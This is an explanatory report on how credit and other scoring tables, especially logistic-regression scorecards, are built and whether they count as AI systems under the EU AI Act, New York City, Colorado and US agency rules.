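# When a Scoring Rule Counts as AI in Law: the EU, New York City, Colorado and US Agencies

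## How a scoring rule is made and why the law must classify it

A scoring rule is any fixed procedure that turns facts about a person into a number or category for use in a decision. Lenders, employers, hospitals and benefit offices rely on such rules, many of which fit on a single page. The simplest kind is the points table, or scorecard, which gives points for each answer or range of values and adds them up. *FasterRisk* (2022), a computer-science paper on how to build points tables, traces their history to the sociologist Ernest Burgess, who in the 1920s scored prisoners from 0 to 21 to estimate their chance of succeeding on parole.

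Laws on artificial intelligence raise the question of whether a scoring table that adds points for income and subtracts them for late payments counts as AI. *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?*, by Poretschkin and Tabea Naeven (2026), opens with such a table. A monthly income of 3,000 or less subtracts four points, and an income above 10,000 adds five. A record with no payment 30 to 59 days late adds eight points, while two or more such payments subtract 29. A bank clerk could calculate the score by hand, yet the two researchers, who work at a German Fraunhofer institute, consider the table's status under EU law unsettled.

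The EU's AI Act imposes heavier duties on high-risk AI systems. Annex III of the Act lists the uses that can make a system high-risk, including judging a person's creditworthiness, selecting job applicants and deciding who is eligible for essential public benefits. Each of these entries covers only "AI systems". A bank's points table is therefore subject to the high-risk rules if it is an AI system and meets the conditions in Article 6 of the Act. The rules do not cover a table that falls outside the definition of an AI system, even if the bank refuses exactly the same people.

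One of the duties at stake is to set up practices for detecting, preventing and correcting bias. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, refers to that duty in its preamble and gives risk-scoring tools for public permits and licences as an example of tools whose bias can shut groups out of a service. Lenders and employers have until 2 December 2027, when the rules for the uses in Annex III begin to apply, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026. The EU postponed these rules, partly because the technical standards were late.

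Colorado's duties start sooner, on 1 January 2027. *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), the Colorado General Assembly's official summary of an act that the governor signed on 14 May 2026, lists what a business must do when a covered tool helps to make a decision about a person. The business must give notice that it uses the tool and, if the decision goes against the person, describe the tool's role in plain language within 30 days. The person may also have wrong data corrected and ask for a human to review the decision, though the act itself, *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), limits the right to review to what is "commercially reasonable".

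### Logistic regression

Most of the legal difficulty concerns tables whose numbers come from one statistical method. Logistic regression estimates the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a borrower will repay, from a weighted sum of inputs:

z = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₖxₖ

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Each x is a fact about the applicant, each w is a weight that sets how much that fact counts, and b is a constant. The second line turns the sum z, which can be any number, into a probability p between 0 and 1.

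The form of the equation is fixed before anyone looks at the data, and the data are then used to set the weights. In this step, called fitting, a lender takes past loans whose outcomes it knows, and a computer searches for the values of b and the weights that make those outcomes most probable. The weights then stay the same until somebody fits the model again, and scoring a new applicant takes only arithmetic.

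The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not, so a borrower with a 90% chance of repaying has odds of 9 to 1. In a logistic regression, z is the natural logarithm of the odds, so a weight of w on a yes-or-no fact multiplies the odds by e^w, whatever the other facts about the person. Multiplying odds is the same as adding their logarithms, so a person can combine the weights by adding them.

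### From weights to points

Fitted weights are awkward decimals, so lenders rescale them. They pick a number of points that is to double the odds of repayment, and they pick a score at which the odds have some chosen value. Sinay, Jiang and Jennings (2025), in *Cubic Ridge Regression for Scaling Machine Learning Credit Risk Scores*, give the standard equation, which in the notation used here is:

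score = base score + (points to double the odds / ln 2) × (z − ln(base odds))

The odds are the ratio of good borrowers to bad ones, so a higher score means a safer borrower. If every 20 points double the odds, the developer multiplies each weight by 20/ln 2, or about 28.85, and rounds the result to a whole number.

A hypothetical lender looks at only two facts about each applicant. For each fact, it gives one range, the starting range, a weight of zero and measures the other ranges against it. An applicant in the starting range for both facts has odds of 10 to 1 and a score of 600.

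| Fact | Range | Fitted weight | Weight × 28.85 | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly income | under 2,000 | −0.35 | −10.1 | −10 |
| | 2,000 to 3,999 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| | 4,000 or more | 0.45 | 13.0 | 13 |
| Late payments in two years | none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| | one | −0.96 | −27.7 | −28 |
| | two or more | −1.80 | −51.9 | −52 |

The weight of −0.96 for one late payment becomes −28 points. It multiplies the odds of repayment by e^(−0.96), or about 0.38. An applicant who earns 4,500 and has never paid late scores 613, which corresponds to odds of nearly 16 to 1 and a 94% chance of repaying. With one late payment, the same applicant scores 585, which corresponds to odds of about 6 to 1 and an 86% chance of repaying. A lender with a cut-off of 590 would reject the applicant because of that one late payment.

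Rounding does little harm on a scale like this one, because it shifts each entry by at most half a point, which changes the odds by less than 2%. It matters more in tables that use very small numbers, such as one or two points per item. Ustun and Rudin (2016) warn in *Learning Optimized Risk Scores* that scaling and rounding can worsen the match between predicted and observed risk in ways that are hard to fix.

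The choice of scale is a convention. Sinay and colleagues set 650 points at odds of about 4.7 to 1, with the odds doubling every 30 points. *Transparency, Auditability and eXplainability of Machine Learning Models in Credit Scoring* (2020), which compares a traditional scorecard with more complex models, sets 500 points at odds of 50 to 1, with the odds doubling every 20 points. A three-digit score also does not reveal what kind of model produced it. Sinay and colleagues used XGBoost, a machine-learning method that combines many decision trees, rather than a points table, and then converted the model's output to the scale of an ordinary credit score.

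### Cutting variables into ranges

In the invented table, a person or a program, not the regression, split income at 2,000 and 4,000. Cutting a variable into ranges like this is called binning, and each range, or bin, then gets its own points.

An analyst can choose the cuts from experience or by following a regulator's conventions. Another option is to decide on a number of ranges and let a computer place the cuts so that each range holds the same number of people. Poretschkin describes a third method, common in credit scoring, in which an algorithm looks at who defaulted and searches for the cuts that best separate good borrowers from bad ones. The algorithm measures how mixed a group is by its entropy:

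H = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is the share of each outcome in the group. Entropy is zero when everyone in the group repaid or everyone defaulted, and highest when the group is split evenly.

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 past borrowers defaulted, which gives an entropy of 0.469. A cut at an income of 3,000 puts 400 people below the line, of whom 70 defaulted, and 600 above it, of whom 30 defaulted. The average entropy of the two groups, weighted by size, is 0.439, so this cut reduces entropy by 0.030. A cut at 5,000 puts 700 people below the line, with 88 defaults, and 300 above it, with 12, and reduces entropy by only 0.014. The algorithm therefore chooses the cut at 3,000. It then repeats the search inside each group until it meets a stopping rule.

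People still set limits on the search. Poretschkin reports that, in common practice, every range must hold at least 5% of the cases and include both good and bad borrowers, and risk must move in one direction as the variable rises. An income table that gave middle earners the worst scores would be hard to explain to a customer.

Many lenders also replace each range with its "weight of evidence" before they fit the regression. This is the logarithm of the share of all good borrowers who fall in the range divided by the share of all bad borrowers who do. In the earlier example, the group below 3,000 holds 330 of the 900 good borrowers and 70 of the 100 bad ones, so its weight of evidence is ln(0.367/0.70), about −0.65. The regression then needs only one weight for income as a whole. Lenders multiply that weight by each range's weight of evidence and rescale the result to get the range's points.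 The cuts matter more in this version because they fix the relative values of a variable's ranges before the regression begins.

### Three tables that look alike

A points table has three parts that a person or a computer may have supplied: the variables, the ranges and the weights. The comparison of laws uses three example tables throughout, which differ only in whether a person or a computer supplied each part.

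| | Variables | Ranges | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table A | human experts | human experts | human experts |
| Table B | people | people | logistic regression |
| Table C | algorithms working on data | algorithms working on data | algorithms working on data |

Different methods can produce identical scoring tables. A committee of loan officers could have agreed on the invented lender's points column, analysts could have chosen the rows and fitted the weights, or a program could have done everything. An odd cut such as 3,332.50 might reveal that a program made the table, but an analyst could quickly round it off. The cuts for late payments reveal even less, because late payments come in whole numbers and there are few places to cut.

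Two real medical scores show that a reader cannot tell from a table's layout whether a committee or an algorithm produced it. CHADS₂, a score for the risk of stroke, gives one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and an age of 75 or more, and two points for an earlier stroke or mini-stroke. A total of zero means a risk of 1.9%, and a total of six means a risk of 18.2%. According to Ustun and Rudin, a panel of experts chose the variables and the points, which makes it a Table A. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a survey of models that people can read, prints a table for sleep apnea. It gives four points for an age of 60 or more, four for high blood pressure, two for a body mass index of at least 30 and two more at 40, and it subtracts six for being female. An algorithm produced that table by selecting the variables and small whole-number points from data.

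Pure cases may be uncommon. Ustun and Rudin describe the usual method as a mixture of preliminary variable selection, then logistic regression, scaling and rounding, with expert judgment along the way. Their own method is close to Table C because it chooses variables and points in one search, though users still supply the candidate variables. Such methods arrived late partly because requiring whole numbers makes the search much harder. *FasterRisk* notes that the problem is NP-hard, meaning no known method solves every case quickly.

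Credit scoring also has hybrids. *Transparency, Auditability and eXplainability of Machine Learning Models in Credit Scoring* describes a traditional scorecard for which an algorithm set the initial ranges and an analyst then revised them by hand. The finished card has 16 variables and falls somewhere between Table B and Table C. Because both the algorithm and the analyst chose the ranges, a law that classified scorecards by who chose them would also need a rule for how much human revision is enough to change the classification.

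How a table was made also doesn't determine how it is used. *An Overview on the Landscape of R Packages for Credit Scoring* (2020), a guide to software for building scorecards, points out that a customer's score is easy to work out by hand even when a regression produced the points. A clerk can add up a score from Table C on paper, and a server can apply Table A to a million applications overnight. A legal test based on computer use therefore has to specify whether it covers making the table, applying it or both, because a computer may be used at either stage, both or neither.

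### What a legal definition can ask

The laws compared here classify scoring rules by some combination of how the rule was made, what kind of output it gives, and how much that output counts in the decision.

Only asking how each table was made can distinguish Tables A, B and C. The answer requires evidence from outside the table, such as development records or the memory of the people who built it, and a bank that bought its scorecard from a vendor years ago may have neither. The drafter must also decide whether fitting the weights by computer is enough to count as AI, or whether a computer must also have chosen the variables or ranges.

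A definition based on output treats the three tables alike, because each produces a score. Such a definition is far easier to check, but it applies widely, so a legislature that adopts it will probably need to exempt ordinary office arithmetic.

How much a score counts in a decision depends on how the lender uses it, regardless of the table's origin or form. The score determines the outcome if the invented lender automatically rejects everyone below 590, but it may have very little effect if a loan officer reads the whole file and glances at the score near the end. A law could therefore cover the same table at one bank but not at another.

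The EU AI Act defines an AI system mostly by how it was made, requiring that it be able to infer how to generate its outputs. New York City's Local Law 144 covers hiring and promotion tools, and its test depends both on whether a computer chose the inputs and weights and on how far the employer relies on the result. Before Colorado's 2024 act on AI systems took effect, the legislature replaced it with a 2026 act that Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, calls narrower. Whether the 2026 act covers a tool depends on the tool's output and its influence on the decision, and hardly at all on how the tool was made. US federal agencies use several definitions, some of which depend on whether a system learned from data.

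## The EU AI Act: whether a logistic regression infers

Under the EU AI Act, a scoring rule can be an AI system only if it "infers" how to generate its outputs. The European Commission's first draft of the definition, proposed in April 2021, did not contain that word. It covered any software that was built with a technique listed in Annex I and generated outputs such as predictions or decisions. The list included machine learning; logic- and knowledge-based approaches, such as expert systems, which apply knowledge supplied by human specialists; and statistical approaches, Bayesian estimation, and search and optimisation methods. Under that draft, a lender's scoring rule with weights fitted by logistic regression would have been an AI system, with no separate test of the software's capabilities.

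The Council of the EU, where national governments negotiate, removed the statistical entry from its December 2022 version. Its definition covered systems that infer how to achieve their objectives using machine learning or logic- and knowledge-based approaches. The change made no difference for logistic regression, because the Council's recitals (the explanatory paragraphs before the articles of an EU law) listed it among the statistical techniques that belong to machine learning.

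The European Parliament dropped the list of techniques from its definition of June 2023. Recital 6a of its text said that "comparably simpler techniques", such as decision trees, could also leave legal gaps for the Act to address, in particular when developers combined them with machine learning. After negotiators reached a political agreement in December 2023, seven associations of banks, finance companies, fintech firms and credit bureaus proposed two changes to that sentence in a joint statement, the European Banking Federation's *Understanding Credit Scoring*. They wanted to add linear and logistic regression to the simpler techniques and to insert the word "only", so that the recital would bring regression under the Act only inside a hybrid system that also used machine learning.

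The final Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, contains neither the Council's sentence nor the associations' version of Parliament's. No statistical method appears in the definition or in Recital 12, which explains it. Little follows from the omission, because lawmakers may have changed their minds about the examples or just decided that a list of techniques would date too fast.

### Why the definition turns on inference

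*Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) divides the final definition into seven elements. An AI system is (1) a machine-based system that (2) operates "with varying levels of autonomy" and (3) "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". It has (4) explicit or implicit objectives, and it (5) "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". Those outputs (6) may be decisions, recommendations, predictions or content, and (7) can influence a physical or virtual environment. A credit score on a bank's computer easily meets most of these elements, because it is a prediction, serves an objective and affects whether someone gets a loan.

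The autonomy requirement is easy to meet. Recital 12 describes autonomy as "some degree of independence of actions from human involvement", and the European Commission accepts in paragraph 18 of its guidelines that a system can meet this requirement if a person supplies the inputs and the system then generates an output by itself. A spreadsheet that returns a score after a clerk types in an income does that, whichever of the three example tables it contains. Adaptiveness, the ability to go on learning while in use, is optional because Article 3(1) provides only that a system "may" have it, so a model that its developer trains once and never changes can still be an AI system.

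The remaining condition is inference, which the Commission calls an "indispensable condition". Recital 12 uses the word for both the process of obtaining outputs and a capability to derive models or algorithms from inputs or data. The first meaning could not separate AI from other software, because every program that returns a result obtains an output from an input. In paragraph 29, the Commission therefore ties the phrase "infers how to generate outputs" to the building phase, in which a developer uses AI techniques to make the system. Two identical scoring tables can therefore have different legal status if only one was built with such techniques.

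The two kinds of technique in Recital 12 are machine learning, which learns from data how to achieve an objective, and logic- and knowledge-based approaches. The Commission's first example of machine learning is supervised learning, in which a system learns from past cases labelled with the right answer. Paragraph 33 gives the example of a spam filter that learns from emails people have labelled "spam" or "not spam". A developer can build such a filter with logistic regression. Each x records whether a certain word occurs in the email, each weight measures how strongly that word points to spam, and p is the probability that the email is spam. A developer who instead uses past loans labelled "repaid" or "defaulted" gets the invented lender's model.

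The fitting works in the same way in both cases. The computer looks for the constant and the weights that maximise

ℓ = Σ [ y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p) ]

where the sum runs over all past loans, and y is 1 if the borrower repaid and 0 if not. A borrower who repaid adds ln 0.9, or about −0.11, if the model had given that borrower a 90% chance of repaying. The same borrower adds ln 0.5, or about −0.69, if the model had given a 50% chance. Paragraph 24 of the guidelines gives the optimisation of "some cost function, a probability" as an example of an objective that a developer can encode in an AI system.

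Under the Commission's general account of inference, Table B is an AI system because a computer derived its weights from labelled data. Table C qualifies even more clearly.

### What the guidelines leave out

In paragraph 41 the European Commission writes that some systems can "infer in a narrow manner" and still fall outside the definition, because they have only a limited capacity to analyse patterns and adjust their output autonomously. This reason is hard to reconcile with paragraph 23, under which a system need not adjust itself at all. The Commission then lists four groups of exceptions.

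| Group | Paragraphs | Examples in the guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Systems for improving mathematical optimisation | 42–45 | a learned model that stands in for cloud physics in a weather simulation; software that allocates satellite bandwidth |
| Basic data processing | 46–47 | a database query; an ordinary spreadsheet; a dashboard of sales figures |
| Classical heuristics | 48 | a chess program that looks ahead and rates positions by fixed rules |
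| Simple prediction | 49–51 | a forecast that a share price will equal its historical average; last week's average temperature as the forecast for tomorrow |

None of these examples involves a judgement about a person. Table A fits most easily under basic data processing, which the Commission describes as following "fixed human-programmed rules" with no learning, reasoning or modelling at any stage of the system's life. Tables B and C cannot fit that category because a computer learned their weights. If they are outside the definition, it must be because of paragraph 42, which mentions logistic regression, or paragraph 49.

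### Two readings of paragraph 42

The Commission first published the guidelines in February 2025. Bertuzzi (2025) immediately reported, in *AI developers, users see guidelines on EU's definition of AI system*, that the Commission had excluded systems based on logistic regression, as banks in particular had requested. A day later, the Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a human rights organisation, concluded in *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025) that the Act covers logistic regression.

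Both views rest on the same sentence in paragraph 42, which excludes systems that improve mathematical optimisation, or that speed up or approximate "traditional, well established optimisation methods, such as linear or logistic regression methods". Grammatically, regression is an example of the methods that the excluded systems speed up. A bank might need an hour to fit a regression to millions of loans, while a learned shortcut might find nearly the same weights in a minute. The sentence excludes the shortcut, but it does not obviously exclude the scorecard that the bank then builds from the weights.

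The ICCL finds support for this narrow reading in paragraph 45, where the Commission contrasts changes that make a system compute faster with "adjustments of their decision making models". The ICCL argues that fitting a regression to decide who is eligible for a benefit is the second kind of change, because the fitted weights are the decision-making model. The examples also favour the narrow reading, since machine learning assists an established calculation in both the weather simulation and the satellite network, and neither system scores people.

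The next sentences of paragraph 42 support the opposite reading. The Commission explains that "those models" have the capacity to infer but do not go beyond basic data processing, and adds that long and settled use may be a sign of this. Logistic regression has been used for a long time, so it would be odd if the Commission were describing a newly trained approximation of it instead. It would also be strange for a learned approximation of a regression to count as basic data processing when the regression itself did not. Bertuzzi's remark about the banks' request makes it quite likely that the Commission meant to exclude regression and drafted the sentence badly.

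The wide reading conflicts with the Act, whatever the Commission meant. Recital 12 says that an AI system's capacity to infer "transcends basic data processing by enabling learning, reasoning or modelling", so any system that infers goes beyond basic data processing. Paragraph 42 of the guidelines, however, requires that some systems infer without going beyond it. The ICCL points out that any one of learning, reasoning or modelling is enough under the recital, and a fitted regression involves at least learning and modelling. Paragraph 46 also reserves the term "basic data processing" for systems that involve none of the three at any stage, and a regression could not meet that description while a developer was fitting it.

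The European Commission acknowledges in paragraph 7 of its guidelines that they are not binding and that only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. Recital 12 carries more weight than the guidelines because the lawmakers adopted it with the Act, and the Court often uses recitals to interpret a law's articles. A court is therefore more likely to adopt the narrow reading, under which Tables B and C are both AI systems. The wide reading excludes Table B but leaves Table C in doubt, since the algorithms that chose its variables and ranges did something other than regression. Poretschkin and Naeven, the Fraunhofer researchers, propose a framework for such cases.

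The Commission formally adopted the guidelines on 29 July 2025, almost six months after the ICCL's statement, without removing any of the phrases the ICCL had quoted in its criticism.

### Performance as a legal test

Paragraph 49 also excludes every machine-based system "whose performance can be achieved via a basic statistical learning rule", even if the system technically relies on machine learning. The Commission does not define a basic rule. Its examples are averages, such as a support desk's mean time to resolve a request, and it describes them as baselines against which a developer can judge a better model.

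A logistic regression with no inputs predicts the average. Section 1's example had 1,000 past borrowers, of whom 900 repaid. If the lender fits only the constant, the computer sets b at ln 9, or about 2.20, and the model gives everyone a 90% chance of repaying. Suppose the lender adds one input, which is 1 if the applicant earns more than 3,000 and 0 otherwise. The constant becomes 1.55, the weight is 1.39, and the model gives the lower earners an 82.5% chance and the higher earners a 95% chance. The average gives both groups the same chance, so one input is enough to outperform the Commission's example. If paragraph 49 is about averages, hardly any working scorecard qualifies for it.

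A lender could reply that logistic regression is itself a basic statistical learning rule, but the paragraph would then exclude far more than regression. If a bank tested a neural network and found that a regression ranked its borrowers just as well, the network would also fall outside the definition, because a basic rule can achieve its performance. If the economy then changed and the regression no longer matched the network's performance, the same network would become an AI system although nobody had altered it. Vendors would also have a reason to show that their complex models were no better than simple ones.

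Paragraph 49 also does not specify which measure of performance counts, on whose data, or how close a simple rule must come, all of which a regulator would need to know. The ICCL objects to using performance as a test at all, calling it an "excuse" for leaving out techniques that the Commission itself recognises as machine learning. It likewise considers long use, mentioned in paragraph 42, irrelevant to whether a system infers. Age would be a strange criterion in any case, because the guidelines count early expert systems for medical diagnosis as AI.

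### Expert systems and rules that people wrote

Recital 12 excludes systems that run on "rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations" but includes systems that reason from knowledge people have encoded. An expert system consists of rules that people wrote, so the recital seems to both exclude and include it. Data Protection Report's *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025), a law firm's commentary, attributes the contradiction to the recital and finds that the guidelines make it worse.

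The European Commission lists "search and optimisation methods" in paragraph 39 among the techniques that make a system AI. But in paragraph 48 it excludes a chess program that uses minimax, a search method that works through possible moves and replies and picks the move with the best guaranteed result. Paragraph 39 also includes expert systems that draw conclusions from a patient's symptoms, while paragraph 55 mentions in passing "certain non-AI medical device expert systems". The Commission does not explain how to tell the two kinds of medical system apart.

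One possible test is whether people wrote out the answer or left the program to work it out. Suppose loan officers give a program two rules: an applicant with less than a year in a job has an unstable income, and an applicant with an unstable income and large debts needs a guarantor. The program can combine the rules to conclude that a recently hired applicant with large debts needs a guarantor, though no officer wrote that down. This looks like inference from encoded knowledge. Table A involves no such inference, because people fixed the points for each answer and the software adds them.

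This line would exclude Table A and include many rule-based systems for deciding benefit claims, but it depends on how a programmer organises the software. A programmer could work through the chain in advance and write the combined rule directly. The new program would give each applicant the same answer as before, but a lawyer could describe it as executing rules that people defined. The distinction is also hard to draw for the stroke score CHADS₂. A calculator for that score only adds up points, yet it encodes medical knowledge and draws a conclusion from a patient's conditions, much as paragraph 39 describes.

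Lawmakers intended some systems to qualify as AI without learning from data. For high-risk AI systems "not using techniques involving the training of AI models", the Act applies its data-quality requirements only to the data that developers use for testing. The amending regulation of July 2026 keeps a similar rule (Council of the EU, 2026). If Recital 12 were read to exclude every system with hand-written rules, this provision would apply to few systems.

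### The case made by banks and insurers

The European Banking Federation's joint paper of early 2024 described traditional credit scoring as rule-based, limited in autonomy and transparent, and stressed that such methods do not keep learning or modify themselves. These descriptions are accurate for a finished scorecard, but the final Act uses a different test. Article 3(1) makes adaptiveness optional, requires very little autonomy and does not mention transparency. Parliament's Recital 6a had mentioned the opacity of AI as a reason to regulate it, which may be why the associations wanted to build on that recital.

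The associations also cited the European Central Bank's 2021 opinion on the draft Act. According to their summary, the bank found that credit models are "not risky" if they use simple techniques, such as regression or decision trees, on their own and under human supervision. The associations attributed a similar view to the European Banking Authority. Low risk is relevant to which uses the Act should treat as high-risk, a question the Act handles separately from the definition of an AI system. For credit scoring, lawmakers made only one exception to the high-risk list, for systems that detect financial fraud.

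German banks and insurers made a more detailed case on 23 April 2026. The German Banking Industry Committee's *Key Considerations for the Implementation of the AI Act* (2026) presents the position of a financial sector of about 2,500 companies. The committee reads paragraph 42 as an explicit exclusion of linear and logistic regression and asks the Commission to confirm it. It argues that regression models have a fixed structure and that anyone can reproduce their results and see the effect of each variable. It says banks already validate these models independently, document changes and test them against later outcomes, so the AI Act would duplicate existing controls. It adds that companies have made investment decisions based on the 2025 guidelines.

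The committee accepts that logistic regression can be part of an AI system. It distinguishes between a standalone model with stable variables chosen by professionals and a larger system in which other components shape the decision. In its view, a component shapes the decision if it selects or generates variables in a way that predefined rules do not fully determine, changes the weights "dynamically or data-drivenly", or keeps learning over time.

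This proposal would not help every lender. An algorithm selected the variables in Table C, so that table could fail the committee's own test. Table B passes only if the test leaves out the step in which a computer set the weights from data. The committee is evidently thinking of changes during use, but the Commission places inference mainly in the building phase. The committee also lists classical expert systems in health insurance among the methods outside the definition. Here it departs from the guidelines it otherwise defends, which count expert systems as AI in paragraph 39.

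The argument from existing supervision is stronger, but it supports lighter duties rather than an exclusion. The Council of the EU's text of the 2026 regulation lists bias, unpredictable behaviour, poor accuracy, vulnerability to attack and lack of transparency as risks of AI systems. A small regression is easy to predict and inspect, but it can still learn a bias from past lending decisions through the same fitting step as a more complex model. Even with an exclusion, banks would still be subject to other law, such as the rule on automated decisions in the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation.

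### Developments since April 2026

The German Banking Industry Committee wrote its paper because it worried that the exclusion might not last. It cites "indications" that the AI Office, the Commission department that oversees much of the Act, may be reconsidering its interpretation and extending the definition to common statistical methods. It also says that some national supervisory authorities have had difficulties with interpretation. It identifies neither the authorities nor the source of the indications, so the paper shows that a large industry was worried but is weak evidence of what the AI Office intended.

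Four weeks later, on 19 May, the Commission released for comment its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), which could have settled the matter but did not. The draft begins with the requirement that a system must be an AI system, but refers readers to the 2025 guidelines for the meaning of that term. The Commission's web page on the AI Act still directed readers there in October 2026. The Commission has neither withdrawn paragraph 42 nor explained it. It does not seem to have finalized the high-risk guidelines by early December 2026, and they too will not be binding.

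The part on credit in the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) does not mention logistic regression. Its main example of a high-risk use is an AI system that creates "a numerical representation of a natural person's creditworthiness" from payment behaviour and income, to support a decision on a consumer loan or mortgage. Apart from the words "AI system", this describes the invented lender's table exactly. An insurance example similarly describes a system that predicts the yearly medical costs of a risk group, a task for which insurers commonly use regression.

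For a scorecard that does count as an AI system, the draft specifies fairly precisely which uses are high-risk. A credit agency's score is high-risk even if another company makes the decision. Systems that only set prices, or only monitor loans after the bank has granted them, are not. The European Commission also excludes credit for purposes it considers inessential, such as premium credit cards and travel loans. A model that a bank uses solely to calculate how much capital it must hold is not high-risk, but it becomes high-risk if the bank also uses it to assess applicants. Where a bank has separate models for the two jobs, the Commission wants a case-by-case decision on whether they form one AI system or two, again referring to Article 3(1) and the 2025 guidelines.

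Lawmakers did not change the definition of an AI system when they amended the Act. In Article 3, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 rewrites only the definition of a "safety component" and adds definitions of two classes of smaller company, as the text from the Council of the EU shows. The amendment does not include the express exclusion for regression that some banks wanted.

The Court of Justice might clarify the definition, but the first cases are poorly suited to that. In Case C-806/24, the telecoms company Yettel Bulgaria is suing a customer over unpaid bills. According to Inside Global Tech's *CJEU receives questions on the AI Act relating to automated decision making* (2025), the customer argues that the company's automatic calculation of fees falls under Article 86(1), which gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions based on high-risk AI systems. A court in Sofia sent 17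 questions to the Court of Justice in November 2024. The first question in the Official Journal of the European Union's *Request for a preliminary ruling from the Sofiyski rayonen sad* (2025) concerns that article.

In May 2026, Smith's *First EU AI Act cases in front of the courts* (2026) listed this case and a second one, C-245/25, and Smith judged that neither could yet succeed under Article 86. One question in the second case, reproduced on the website EU Law Radar, is whether an expert's check of an algorithm's result satisfies the right to an explanation. MLex's *Bulgarian questions on 'high-risk AI' reach top EU court* (2026) reports a question closer to the definition, which is whether "high-risk AI system" covers software that simulates a road accident from data that an expert enters. The Court might have to consider what separates inference from calculation, but it could instead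 decide only that accident reconstruction is not on the list of high-risk uses.

### The timetable

The definition has applied since 2 February 2025, together with the Act's bans on practices such as social scoring. The high-risk duties for the uses in Annex III were originally due on 2 August 2026 but now start on 2 December 2027. The Council of the EU's text cites late technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities as reasons for the delay. By October 2026 the standards bodies had published one of the harmonised standards, on quality management, and were still working on the rest, according to the European Parliament. Banks welcomed the extra time, according to the headline of Clancy (2026), *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act*.

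Many existing scorecards may escape the duties for longer. Article 111(2) of the Act exempts high-risk systems already in use before a cut-off date unless their design changes significantly, though systems intended for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030. The European Commission's draft high-risk guidelines are inconsistent about the cut-off. The general part gives it as 2 August 2026, but the part on credit uses the date when the high-risk rules begin to apply, which is now 16 months later. A scorecard that a bank introduced in early 2027 would be exempt only under the second date.

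Lenders refit their scorecards as borrowers and the economy change, so whether they keep the exemption also depends on what counts as a significant change. For credit scoring, the draft refers to the definition of a material change in the EU's rules on banks' internal risk models. A bank that leaves its old table unchanged keeps the exemption, even if newer data would give fairer or more accurate weights.

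## Two similar credit scorecards classified differently under the EU test

The EU definition depends on how a developer built a system, so applying it to a scorecard requires deciding how much of the scorecard a computer can produce before the scorecard counts as AI. In June 2026 the Fraunhofer researchers Poretschkin and Naeven proposed a scale for this and tested it on two credit scorecards they built from the same data. The scorecards rank borrowers almost equally well and give nearly the same points for late payments, but they are two levels apart on the scale.

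### Levels of inference

The scale runs from 0 to 4 and grades how far data, rather than people, shaped the rule that turns an applicant's details into a score. It draws on statistical learning theory, which analyses a learning method by the set of rules it could produce.

| Level | What the data determine | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0: fixed mapping | nothing | hand-written rules |
| 1: parametric adaptation | the numbers in a formula that people fixed | logistic regression |
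| 2: structural selection | a choice among options that people listed | automatic selection of variables |
| 3a: structural construction, explicit | a structure that nobody listed in advance | decision tree |
| 3b: structural construction, implicit | relations of similarity between cases | k-nearest neighbours |
| 4: representational construction | the features that the model works with | deep neural network |

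Table A, which experts wrote in full, belongs at level 0. The hypothetical lender's regression on income and late payments is at level 1, because new data can change its weights but cannot add a third variable or split an income range. At level 2, a program chooses from a fixed list of options. For example, eight candidate variables allow 255 combinations, and an analyst could write them all down before looking at any data.

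At level 3, there are too many options to list. A decision-tree algorithm sets the number, position and order of the cuts, and a person can read the resulting tree. The k-nearest-neighbours method belongs at 3b because it assesses an applicant using the most similar past borrowers and produces no rule for a person to read. A deep neural network, at level 4, also derives its own features from the raw data.

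Poretschkin and Naeven consider level 0 certainly outside the Act's definition and levels 3 and 4 inside it, but leave levels 1 and 2 open. A level 1 method learns from data, which fits Recital 12's description of machine learning. But people fixed everything except the numbers, and paragraph 42 of the European Commission's guidelines may exclude regression. Level 2 raises similar but weaker doubts, because the program makes a real choice, though only among options that people gave it. The Commission lists fraud detection systems "trained on labelled transaction data" as an example of AI and sets no minimum complexity for the model, which gives some support for counting level 1 as AI.

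Supervisors have not settled the point either. In November 2025, the supervisory arm of the European Central Bank (ECB) charted the methods that 13 banks used for credit scoring and fraud detection, and noted that there was "no clarity yet" on whether logistic regression is AI under the Act.

Level 1 can be hard to classify even with full knowledge of the system, as a medical case shows. *The EU AI Act Definition of AI System* (Villalobos-Quesada, September 2026) examines SPIDeRR, a logistic regression that estimates the probability of rheumatic disease from an online questionnaire. Researchers chose the variables for their clinical relevance, and a computer fitted the weights. The article reaches no firm classification. It finds that the system inferred during development, because it derived its weights from data, but infers very little or not at all in use, when it does a sum that a person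 could do by hand.

The Commission's position is that an element of the definition may be present in one phase of a system's life and absent in the other. Villalobos-Quesada finds this hard to reconcile with the argument that the use phase should count for more because the Act regulates products on the market. Under that argument, every finished points table would be a fixed mapping, and Tables A, B and C would all drop to level 0.

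### How the researchers built the scorecards

Give Me Some Credit, a public dataset from the competition website Kaggle, covers 150,000 borrowers and has 10 variables for each. The task is to predict who will default, meaning fall more than 90 days behind on a payment. Poretschkin and Naeven dropped age and number of dependants for ethical reasons, which left eight variables. They built both scorecards on 70% of the records, or 105,000 borrowers, and tested them on the rest. Of those 105,000 borrowers, 7,018 (6.7%) defaulted.

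Both scorecards had to meet the usual constraints on ranges described in section 1. The researchers themselves decided whether risk should rise or fall as each variable increased. They allowed exceptions for people with no recorded income and for a value of zero on some variables, because a person with no loans may have little repayment history. For both scorecards, they replaced each range with its weight of evidence, fitted a logistic regression and converted the result to points, so that every 20 points doubled the odds of repayment.

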